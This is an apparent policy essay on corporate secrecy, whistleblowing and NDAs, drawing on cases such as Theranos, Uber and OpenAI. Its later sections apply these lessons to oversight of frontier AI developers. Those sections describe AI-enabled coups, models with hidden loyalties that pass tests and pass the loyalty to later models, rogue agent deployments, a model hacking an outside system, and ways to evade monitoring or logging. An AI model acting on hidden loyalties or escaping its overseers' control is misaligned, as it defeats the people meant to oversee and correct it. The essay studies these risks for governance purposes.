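| OpenAI and Medicare | From Australian authorities: an agent's break-in | Delay | OpenAI wanted to finish investigating | OpenAI itself | Four weeks after it documented the breach | Delay admitted; no finding of an offence |
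| Google DeepMind | No particular fact identified | Lifetime non-disparagement clause | None reported; Google says it will not enforce the clause against people who leave | Staff, through The Washington Post | Unknown | No |
| Meta | From the public: a former executive's account of misconduct | Non-disparagement clause, arbitration | She agreed to the terms, and her accusations are false | Wynn-Williams, in a memoir | More than seven years after she left | No; disputed, without a full hearing |

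People who had worked inside the company did most of the exposing. The clearest exception is the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported itself. No outside auditor exposed any of the eight cases.

### Could they have told someone in confidence?

Holmes cited competitors to explain her silence, and prosecutors say Saniger did something similar. One way to check such an explanation is to ask whether the company could have told a director, an auditor or a regulator without losing its competitive advantage, since these people normally owe a duty of confidence. If it could have, competition may explain why the company kept the information from the public, but not why it kept it from them.

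The test for legitimate secrecy has to be whether disclosure would weaken the company's advantage over competitors, because a fraud also loses its value when a conscientious director hears of it. It helps to ask what the executive feared the listener would do. An executive protecting a formula worries that the listener will copy it or pass it on, while one hiding a failure worries that the listener will stop a launch or refuse to invest.

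Theranos fails the test on the commercial machines, which Holmes could have revealed to Walgreens under an NDA. It also fails on the Edison's bad quality checks, even if they were legally trade secrets. Holmes says, however, that she did tell the board about the modified machines. If she did, she passed the test with her directors but not with her investors, who could also have signed an NDA.

If the allegations are true, the test is easiest to apply to nate, because the company could have shown a director or an investor the real automation rate in confidence.

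Uber's secrecy had little to do with competitors. Sullivan could have told the general counsel on the first day at no risk to the company. Telling the FTC is a slightly harder case, since reporting the breach would probably have led to publicity. But Uber would then have lost the trust of its customers and drivers, not a technical lead. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the Monsanto case.

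OpenAI's directors could also have learned who owned the Startup Fund without any benefit to a rival. OpenAI has not claimed otherwise, and its defence is that the ownership was unimportant. The test therefore rules out only confidentiality, which nobody has used as an excuse here, and it cannot show whether Altman withheld the fact deliberately or never thought to mention it.

In the Medicare portal case, the test supports telling different people at different times. OpenAI could have told Services Australia immediately, because the agency owned the system and needed to repair it. Keeping the details from the public until the repair was finished would have been reasonable.

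The contracts with former staff give mixed results. OpenAI allegedly required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, which fails the test. The order against Wynn-Williams does better because it lets her file claims with agencies that enforce the law. The arbitrator treated legislators differently because they might repeat what she told them, and that reason resembles the test.

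However, the test assumes a secret with some competitive value. An account of harassment by an executive has none, and neither does criticism that relies on newspaper reports about Google's military work. A company that wants to forbid such criticism needs some other justification. It might argue that both sides freely agreed not to criticize each other, but that is harder to argue when staff had to accept the clause to get the job.

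### Partners, leaks and listeners who want silence

The test is least useful with business partners. A partner can owe a duty of confidence and still be the company best able to exploit what it learns. CardiAQ, which developed artificial heart valves, won its $70 million verdict against a former collaborator. Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner in November 2023, and within days of Altman's dismissal it was offering jobs to the whole staff. An executive who withholds information from such a partner may just be careful. The problem is milder with investors, but it exists because a venture fund may own shares in a competitor or buy some next year.

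In judging secrecy, it usually helps to separate results from methods. A drugstore chain deciding whether to offer a blood test needs to know how often the test is wrong, but seldom needs the design of the machine. A company that refuses to show its method to a possible rival may well be honest, but refusing to show results to someone about to rely on them is much more suspicious. Some results can still be legitimate secrets, such as a list of failed pesticides.

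Regulators can leak company information, and sometimes they publish it deliberately. The Wall Street Journal obtained an unredacted copy of the CMS report on Theranos, and Congress authorized the release of most pesticide safety data. The risk of a leak is a good reason to mark documents confidential and dispute which ones the agency needs, but it does not justify planning an inspector's route to avoid the company's own machines, as prosecutors say Holmes did.

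Telling someone who owes a duty of confidence also achieves little if that person wants the secret kept. As chief executive, Kalanick owed Uber such a duty, but by Sullivan's account he approved the payment to the hackers. The test therefore works only if the listener has the power to act and no personal reason to stay silent.

### Who decided what was confidential

In several of these cases, the person who decided what was confidential also gained from the decision. Holmes, the controlling shareholder of Theranos, asked for its secrecy policy. Sullivan ran the department that had failed to prevent the breach, and he had just testified to the FTC about its work. Saniger sold some of his shares while, according to the SEC, he was hiding the automation rate. If Toner is right, Altman decided by himself that the directors did not need to know about a fund he owned.

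Personal gain alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since executives benefit from almost every secret their company keeps. Apple's managers, for example, presumably profit when a new product surprises everyone. Who the secrecy harms matters more. Apple's secrecy mainly harms its rivals, whereas Saniger's alleged secrecy harmed investors who were relying on his answers.

In some of the AI cases, executives benefited less personally from secrecy. Lawyers probably drafted OpenAI's exit agreement and Google's clause as standard forms, which mostly benefited the companies' reputations. Meta's case against Wynn-Williams protects the executives she accuses, but if her accusations are false, as Meta says, those executives have a fair claim to protection.

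Altman's critics also decided what to keep confidential. Sutskever had a plausible reason for hiding his memo from Altman, but doing so also kept Altman from challenging the evidence in it.

### The companies that nobody exposed

All eight cases are public, which seriously limits any general conclusion. Finding secrecy in every exposed scandal does not show that secrecy leads to scandal, because nearly all companies keep secrets. IPWatchdog argues that most companies combine secrecy with proper oversight, and that Theranos collapsed more because of greed, hubris and denial than because of any problem with trade secret law.

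Figures on NDAs support the objection. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, cite an analysis of 33,000 workers and 1,800 American firms in which 88% of firms used NDAs for at least some staff. Suppose that 10% of companies commit fraud in a given year, a reasonable estimate for large listed ones, and that all of them use NDAs. About 11% of companies with NDAs would then be fraudulent (0.10 / 0.88), compared with 10% of all companies, so learning that a company uses NDAs should barely change anyone's opinion of it. The 88% and 10% figures describe different groups of companies, but the conclusion would hold even if either figure were fairly inaccurate.

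Rarer secrecy practices should be stronger evidence of wrongdoing. Probably few honest companies forbid former staff to acknowledge that an agreement exists, or tell engineers not to let colleagues know whether the product works. But without a count of how many do, it is hard to say how much suspicion these practices deserve.

But the table also has the opposite selection problem. If secrecy helps a fraud survive, the executives who used it most successfully are missing, because nobody has caught them.

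In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated how many such frauds there are using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, about a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients and soon had to find another auditor. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) had reason to examine these companies unusually closely.

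The three economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They assumed that the two groups had been equally likely to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud among the former Andersen clients. Under those assumptions:

Share of frauds normally caught = rate of caught fraud at other companies ÷ rate of caught fraud at former Andersen clients

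They estimated that about one third of frauds are caught, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that someone later caught. Dividing that by one third gives a total of roughly 10%, including undetected fraud, which is the figure used above.

The assumption that the groups were alike holds up fairly well. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies before the scandal. When the economists repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had presumably faded, they found no statistically significant difference. The assumption that scrutiny caught all fraud is surely too strong, but relaxing it would raise the estimate of undetected fraud.

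The estimate has other weaknesses. One of the two measures behind it is based on only 21 frauds, and the other counts corrections to company accounts, which need not involve intent to deceive. "Fraud" in this research mostly means allegations that companies settled out of court. The data also come from large listed companies about 25 years ago, whereas Theranos and nate were private start-ups.

Dyck and colleagues did not measure secrecy either, but the former Andersen clients probably kept their NDAs in 2001. Outsiders looked harder and found about three times as much. The same thing happened on a small scale at the Theranos laboratory, where inspectors found far more in 2015, after a complaint, than in 2013.

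### Who finds the frauds that come out

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The economists read roughly 800 news articles on each case to identify who first set the exposure in motion. They then excluded the cases that the company's own management or board had revealed, which left 152.

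Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers accounted for 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators for 13% each. Auditors found only 10.5% and the SEC 7%, although detecting false accounts is much closer to their job. Giving more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to almost a quarter.

The economists credited a news organization with detecting a fraud only if its story did not attribute the information to a source such as an anonymous employee. By that rule, Theranos and nate would probably both count as employee cases, even though most people remember the reporters. The economists also acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the other detectors they identified, in which case the 17% figure for employees is too low.

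The most useful comparison for understanding employees' silence is between industries. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health-care companies often bill the government, and a person who reports a fraud on the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This suggests that many employees in other industries also know about frauds but decide that speaking is not worth it. Their decision is understandable, since 82% of the employees who came forward by name said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The gap between industries may also exist because ordinary staff can spot false bills more easily than false accounts.

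If the obvious reading is right, fear and contracts may protect more frauds than compartmentalization does. But the study included only frauds that came out, so it missed any that compartmentalization hid completely by keeping every employee from understanding them.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied individual whistleblowers in more detail. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, kept by the Government Accountability Project (an advocacy group) and Wikipedia, and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and the paper gives ranges where the sources left answers unclear.

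At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported. Half made their first report to someone inside it, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Shultz and Cheung also went first to insiders, Holmes and a director, and later to regulators and a reporter. Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, somewhat longer than the secrets at Theranos, Uber and nate lasted.

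At least 90% also understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This may be a sign that compartmentalization often works, because an employee who sees one piece of a fraud and does not recognize it never becomes a whistleblower. At Theranos, according to IPWatchdog, new projects kept staff wondering whether the real breakthrough was being developed in the next room.

At least 17% of the whistleblowers feared legal consequences, which would include a lawsuit over an NDA. At least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. These figures can't show how often legal threats keep people silent, because the sample leaves out anyone who received a lawyer's letter and never spoke up.

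Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only reports that succeeded, that their cases are unusually famous, and that 30 is a small number. They tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who knew and said nothing. The cases' fame may well inflate the retaliation figure, since a whistleblower whose employer thanks her and fixes the problem rarely makes the news. Also, 43% of the cases involved governments, and the most common field was intelligence, where secrecy works very differently than at a start-up.

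### What workers said after states restricted NDAs

None of this research shows what would have happened without the secrecy. To find out, researchers need to compare companies that lost a tool of secrecy with companies that kept it. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, made this comparison possible by restricting employers' use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, while leaving trade secrets protected.

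Sockin and colleagues measured the effect with reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously. The #MeToo movement against sexual harassment was changing what people were willing to say everywhere, so comparing reviews before and after the laws would not have isolated the laws' effect. Comparing the three states with the rest would have mixed in the effects of other workplace laws that these states passed at about the same time.

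The researchers therefore added a third comparison, between industries. About 70% of workers in professional and technical services had signed an NDA, compared with 41% in construction. If the new laws worked by loosening NDAs, ratings in the three states should have fallen most in the industries where NDAs were most common, and by more than any similar change in other states.

In the main calculation, which used about 3.7 million reviews, the average rating fell by about 0.16 stars out of five, or just under 5%, in an industry where 60% of workers had an NDA. Reviews mentioned harassment and bullying 22% more often. Workers wrote about 8% more in the section on a job's disadvantages but no more in the section on its advantages. They also became about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation.

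The paper's published version has slightly larger effects, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Ratings fell by about 6%, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The drop was concentrated among companies that already had low ratings, which partly answers the selection objection. Almost every company uses NDAs, but they seem to conceal more at companies with more problems.

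Worsening workplaces are unlikely to explain the effect, because the other new laws in these states aimed to improve them. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effect to news coverage of NDAs. The larger difficulty is applying the finding to fraud, since it concerns bad working conditions. An employee can recognize harassment without technical knowledge or access to another team's data, so removing the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to let that employee speak. Removing that threat would have done less for a Theranos engineer who did not know how the blood tests were performing.

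Similar laws also seem to have changed what reached the press. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that news coverage of the affected companies increased and became more negative. Most of the increase was in articles about non-financial subjects, such as legal issues and social responsibility. Stock markets reacted more strongly to these articles, so investors were probably learning something new from them.

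These two studies are good evidence that NDAs keep bad news from spreading, but whether NDAs also encourage bad conduct is a separate question. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, has the most direct evidence on that. It found that after states restricted NDAs, workplace safety improved and employers filled vacancies faster. If managers behave better once their staff can talk, silence was presumably letting them behave worse. Other workplace laws passed at about the same time could explain part of the improvement.

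A manager who neglects safety is also very different from a founder who has already lied to investors, because the manager can fix the problem before anyone complains. A founder in Holmes's position cannot make a failed device work, and might respond to employees' new freedom to speak by making sure that fewer of them know anything worth reporting.

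## How far the lesson carries over to AI developers

AI developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than Theranos had. If Siemens had copied Theranos's modified analysers, Theranos would have lost sales. A hostile government that copied a frontier AI developer's best model could use it for cyberattacks, and the developer could not get the model back. But secrecy at an AI developer could also hide something worse than a failed product, because the few people who control a very capable model might use it in ways that nobody else would notice. Nobody has shown that an AI executive has done this.

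### The security case

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Once a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights, the company can't cancel the copy the way it would change a stolen password, and it can't rely on a lawsuit as it could against a rival that took a trade secret.

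Theft by a state is a realistic worry. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews that used the research institute RAND's five-level scale. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, but it needs level 4 or 5 to resist hackers working for a government. Two people familiar with the matter put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

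Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had written that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states using previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that no frontier developer met that standard. Smaller attackers have also succeeded, including researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, who broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

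Some findings are also dangerous to publish. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Publishing the details would help anyone who has stored other people's encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so keeping the details secret is easy to defend. But the NSA revealed that the discoveries exist, which lets banks and governments start replacing their encryption without teaching anyone how to break it.

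### How OpenAI tightened access in 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had restricted what employees could learn about one another's work. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls the practice "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff cleared for the project could discuss it only with one another. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, to keep the model weights from leaking. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* mentions fingerprint scans, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) stricter vetting of staff.

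The tightening sped up after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on another model's answers. DeepSeek had not commented on the claim. A person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. In September 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

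Information tenting does little to prevent distillation, which relies on answers the model gives to ordinary users. It does help against spies on the staff and engineers who take the company's methods to a competitor. American authorities warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data, so OpenAI had good reason to worry about spies whatever DeepSeek had done.

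Tenting also makes oversight harder. OpenAI's independent directors reportedly heard about the GPT-4 test in India only from an employee in a hallway. Under tenting, fewer employees would know about such a test, and those who did might think they needed clearance to mention it to a director. There is no evidence that OpenAI introduced tenting to weaken oversight or has used it to hide wrongdoing.

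OpenAI has since become worried about its models escaping, as well as about thieves breaking in. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that the company paused training for that long after one of its models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also halted some "internal activities" with a new model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Representative Ted Lieu's website. The public could learn of both decisions without being told how to build either model.

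### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse or warn someone. AI systems that could do the same work would remove that need.

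Two of the routes they describe, exclusive access and secret loyalty, could begin inside an AI developer. If only a company's leaders had access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, they could use it to build up power before rivals or the government had anything comparable. Someone could also train a model to secretly serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. The model might pass its tests and be deployed in a government or an army before acting on that loyalty. If it helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

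The argument concerns systems more capable than today's, and the plotters would face several obstacles. They would have exclusive access only as long as the company kept its lead. A model's secret loyalty would have to go undetected in tests by people who may be looking for it, and a model that can plan a coup on a computer would still need some way to act in the world. But strict secrecy would help the plotters with the first two obstacles, because rivals and governments would know less about the lead and fewer people could test the model.

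The three researchers recommend that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. Handing out copies of the weights would conflict with the security case, but letting outsiders use the model on the developer's own computers, as customers already do, conflicts much less.

Security teams worry about an engineer who copies the weights. Davidson and his co-authors, who research coups, worry more about the executives who give engineers their orders. Compartmentalization makes theft by an engineer harder, but it could help an executive hide a project, since executives normally decide who has clearance.

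### A product that works, and no customer to notice

Theranos had to stage demonstrations to hide a failing device. An AI developer whose model works better than outsiders know can hide this more easily, by saying nothing. Its investors have no losses to complain about, and anyone who tests its public product will find that it works.

Companies like to advertise their best models, which works against this kind of secrecy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it. A developer that needs to raise money will struggle to keep quiet about its best model for long, but it can publicize the model and still hide one of the ways it uses that model.

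Concealment is even easier when a developer uses a model only inside the company, because no customers can notice that something is wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public can see little of this use, and that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system.

Internal uses sometimes affect outsiders. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked another organization's system. But the victim of such an incident may not notice it, as Services Australia did not until OpenAI emailed. If a developer used a model only to write plans or carry out research, the model would leave no traces on outsiders' computers.

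### When AI agents replace the people who might object

People outside a company often cannot tell what its software is doing to them. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a lawyer for job seekers who accused Facebook of letting employers show advertisements only to men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Because companies can also refuse to reveal their algorithms, Katyal proposes stronger whistleblower protection to counter trade secrecy. This protection helps only if someone inside the company knows what the software is doing.

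AI agents could reduce the number of people who know about a developer's wrongdoing. If each person who understands a wrongful project independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 30 such people does so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If agents do most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance falls to about 14%.

But people do not decide independently whether to report wrongdoing. None of the roughly thirty people at Uber who knew of the breach told the FTC, perhaps because each could see that the others thought the matter closed. Thirty people may therefore offer much less protection than the calculation suggests, in which case automation would also remove less. It is still fairly clear that automation would reduce protection, because a project that only the executive understands has no potential whistleblower.

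No developer has reached that point, but they are automating quickly. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with an early version of Mythos. A company may use such a gain to do more with the same staff, but it could also use it to run a small secret project with fewer people.

An AI agent could refuse an order or report it. Whether it does depends on its training, and an executive who controls that training could remove the tendency or choose a version of the model without it. The company can also delete any information the agent has about a project, whereas an employee who objects may resign and take what they know to a reporter.

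AI agents make concealment harder in one way, because they can leave much fuller records than people do. A developer can log every instruction an agent receives and every step it takes, often with its written reasoning. Investigators of Theranos had to reconstruct what executives were thinking from a few text messages. With complete logs, an investigator could read what an agent had been told to do, if someone independent could see the logs before the executive had them deleted.

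### An order from the chief executive

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer tells three engineers to use an unreleased model to collect damaging information about officials who regulate the company. The company's rules forbid this. He calls it a security project, gives it a codename and tells the engineers not to discuss it with anyone else. The table shows who would find out under strict compartmentalization, and who would find out if one independent reviewer had full access under a duty of confidence.

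| Person or group | Under strict compartmentalization | With one independent reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three engineers | Their part of the task | The same, but they know that someone may ask about it |
| Staff who run the computers | A codename and how much computing power it uses | The same |
| Security staff | A list of people with clearance | The same |
| Safety staff | Nothing, unless their monitoring covers the project | The same |
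| The reviewer | There is no reviewer | The codename, the agents' logs and the engineers' answers |
| Independent directors | Nothing | What the reviewer tells them |
| Competitors and the public | Nothing | Nothing |

Under strict compartmentalization, the computer staff and security staff each hold a clue, but neither has reason to be suspicious, because codenames and short lists of cleared people are normal at such a company. The engineers know the most, and any of them could object, but the chief executive chose them and can fire them.

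The reviewer could start by comparing the computing records with a list of approved uses. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a "decision register" for every programme that deploys frontier systems, in which an entry's contents may be kept secret but not its existence. If a codenamed project is using the model and has no entry, the reviewer can ask for its logs. She can then tell the independent directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, without revealing to competitors how the model works.

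The arrangement could fail in several ways. Collecting information on a dozen officials might take so little computing power that the project would not stand out. The chief executive could use computers outside the reviewer's access or tell the engineers to switch off logging, though the reviewer might notice the gap. If a model had a secret loyalty that it had not yet acted on, the reviewer might find nothing unusual in its logs. The directors might also side with the chief executive or, like those at Theranos, lack the votes to remove him. The reviewer would then need permission to go to a regulator.

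A reviewer is also one more person for a spy to bribe or hack. Even if 50 employees can already read the logs of various projects, she is probably a better target than any of them because she can enter every compartment. The company can limit the danger by letting her read records on its own premises and never giving her a copy of the weights. She can usually learn what people are doing with the model without being able to run it elsewhere.

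### What developers could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions that developers should answer about their internal models. Their definition of an internally deployed model is broader than usual because it includes publicly available models that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training data or maintaining the systems that run other models. The questions cover what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safety measures it has, and how it governs their use.

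They recognize that companies may resist answering everything, so they suggest starting with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for in its models, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures cover the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

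Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. They would publish a general summary and confidentially give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. This division follows much the same logic as the duty-of-confidence test.

The four priority questions deal mainly with models that misbehave. They would help less with the executive in the example, whose model does exactly what he wants. Two other questions on the full list would be more useful: who has access to the internal models, and which uses the company forbids. Charnock and colleagues note that information about access would help outsiders judge how concentrated control over a model is, but did not include it among the four priorities.

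Some objections to disclosure are serious. A company that reveals how it monitors its models may help attackers, or the models themselves, evade that monitoring. If it reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may rush to do the same. Developers may also avoid examining their own practices closely if they would have to publish what they found. Charnock and colleagues propose summaries, delayed publication and confidential reports to address most of these objections. They admit that confidentiality does not protect a company from a regulator that objects to what it reads, but that risk hardly justifies withholding the information from the regulator.

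Written reports are also hard to verify, since a developer could understate a risk without outsiders knowing. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because false statements would leave a written record. That looks optimistic given Uber's statements to the FTC and Saniger's alleged email about the automation rate. A written record helps to punish a false statement only after someone has exposed it.

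### Outside reviews and what staff leave out

An outside reviewer could check whether the reports are true. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines one such check, in which an independent organization assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the company's published plan for managing severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had a framework by May 2025. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning these reviews.

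The reviewer would not judge whether the framework itself was good enough, so a company with lax rules could pass. Frameworks also focus on dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A chief executive who spied on regulators might not violate the framework.

How much a reviewer could discover depends on what the company lets her see. In the cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads public documents and organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. Such a review would almost certainly miss a project known to only three engineers. Their most thorough version adds staff interviews, internal reports, monitoring systems and code.

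Even with that access, employees may not tell a reviewer what they know. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons. Staff may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, believe that nothing will change, or not want to put their pay at risk. The researchers cite an experiment in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward. At an AI developer whose staff own equity, a bad review that delays a product could cost everyone money. Employees may also worry that speaking to an outsider would breach their confidentiality agreements, or that a written record of a known danger would make the company liable if someone later sued.

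Staff can also answer every question honestly and still leave out the most important fact, as Theranos's laboratory director apparently did in 2013 when inspectors did not ask to see the Edisons.

Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection, and a clear statement from management of what confidentiality agreements allow. Private interviews would help less in the example, because the chief executive could easily guess which of the three engineers had talked. It would be better if the reviewer could find the project in the logs without being told about it.

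Reviews can also create the security problems they are meant to catch. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to take customer data from the bank Capital One. They also cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year among thousands of companies. The risk therefore seems small, although an AI model is a more tempting target than most companies' files. Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and limiting what each can see.

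The reviews take money and staff time that smaller developers may not have. The developer would normally choose and pay the reviewer, who may go easy on a large client to keep its business. An accounting firm has experience with audits but knows little about frontier AI, while specialist AI evaluators know frontier AI but have little experience with audits. Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring both, which would cost more.

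### A trial at four companies

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tried a role close to that of the reviewer in the example. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without any human's knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

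The trial is good evidence that an outsider can examine unreleased models without giving their secrets to competitors. METR protects the information with standard security methods. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. METR is compartmentalized too, but the companies' executives do not decide what each METR researcher can see.

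METR's trial is much weaker evidence that outside review would catch wrongdoing by an executive. METR studied what AI agents might do without permission, whereas the agents in the example have the chief executive's permission. METR also relied partly on information that the companies chose to provide, and it writes that the trial "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Each company could remove non-public information about itself, and METR drew attention to a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions.

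The companies could also withdraw without a public announcement at any point before they approved the release of their information. This probably helped persuade four competitors to take part in something new. But a chief executive with something to hide could have withdrawn as soon as the reviewer asked about an unfamiliar codename, and the public would never have known that the company had taken part.

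## Laws that protect disclosure, tested against the cases

American law protects insiders fairly well when they report a crime to the government in confidence, but much less when they warn of a danger that breaks no law or when they speak to the public. The table lists the main rules in force in December 2026.

| Rule | What a person may report | Whom it covers | Permitted recipients | Effect on a contract that forbids the report |
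| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US, 2016) | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation of law | Any individual | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade-secret claims, but no express ban on the contract |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Possible securities violations | Any individual | SEC staff | The company may not use it to impede the report |
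| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Violations of any law or regulation | Employees | Government agencies, and people inside the company who can act | Bans company policies against reporting; less clear for individual contracts |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Catastrophic risks from AI, and violations of SB 53 itself | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who can act | Bans the contract |
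| Whistleblower Directive (EU, 2019) | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, among other laws | Workers, contractors, former staff and others | The employer and authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Nobody can sign the protection away |
| Employment Rights Act (UK, 1996) | Legal breaches, and dangers to health or safety | Workers | The employer, a lawyer and regulators; the press in limited circumstances | The term is void |

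### Reporting to the government in confidence

The trade-secret immunity protects people from lawsuits and criminal charges. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research group LawAI, quotes its main condition, that the person must disclose the secret "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An engineer can therefore give test results that show a fraud to an official, but not to a reporter. The immunity does not stop the company from firing the engineer. A company that does not mention the immunity in its NDAs cannot claim punitive damages or legal fees if it later sues the employee over trade secrets.

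Rule 21F-17 can help before anyone has reported anything. According to Whistleblower Network News, an NDA that restricts reports to the SEC is a violation in itself, and the agency has fined at least one privately held company under the rule. Theranos and nate were also private. A person can report anonymously through a lawyer and, if the penalties exceed $1 million, may receive 10% to 30% of them. But the SEC polices securities, so an AI researcher who wants to report a danger can use the rule only if the company has also misrepresented that danger to investors.

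### California's threshold

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of these laws written for AI developers. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised the state's governor that protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators would reveal more than companies' own disclosures.

The law covers a danger to the public only if it results from a "catastrophic" risk, which Sayidali and colleagues explain means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Suppose a tester finds that a model could carry out a cyberattack on a regional hospital network, and estimates 30 deaths and $400 million in damage. The harm she warns about would fall below both thresholds.

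The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as through a biological weapon, a cyberattack by the model or the model's escape from its developer's control. LawAI, writing about an earlier draft with similar limits, gave the example of a model that helps terrorists make conventional explosives. A warning about that model would probably not qualify under the final law either, no matter how many people were at risk.

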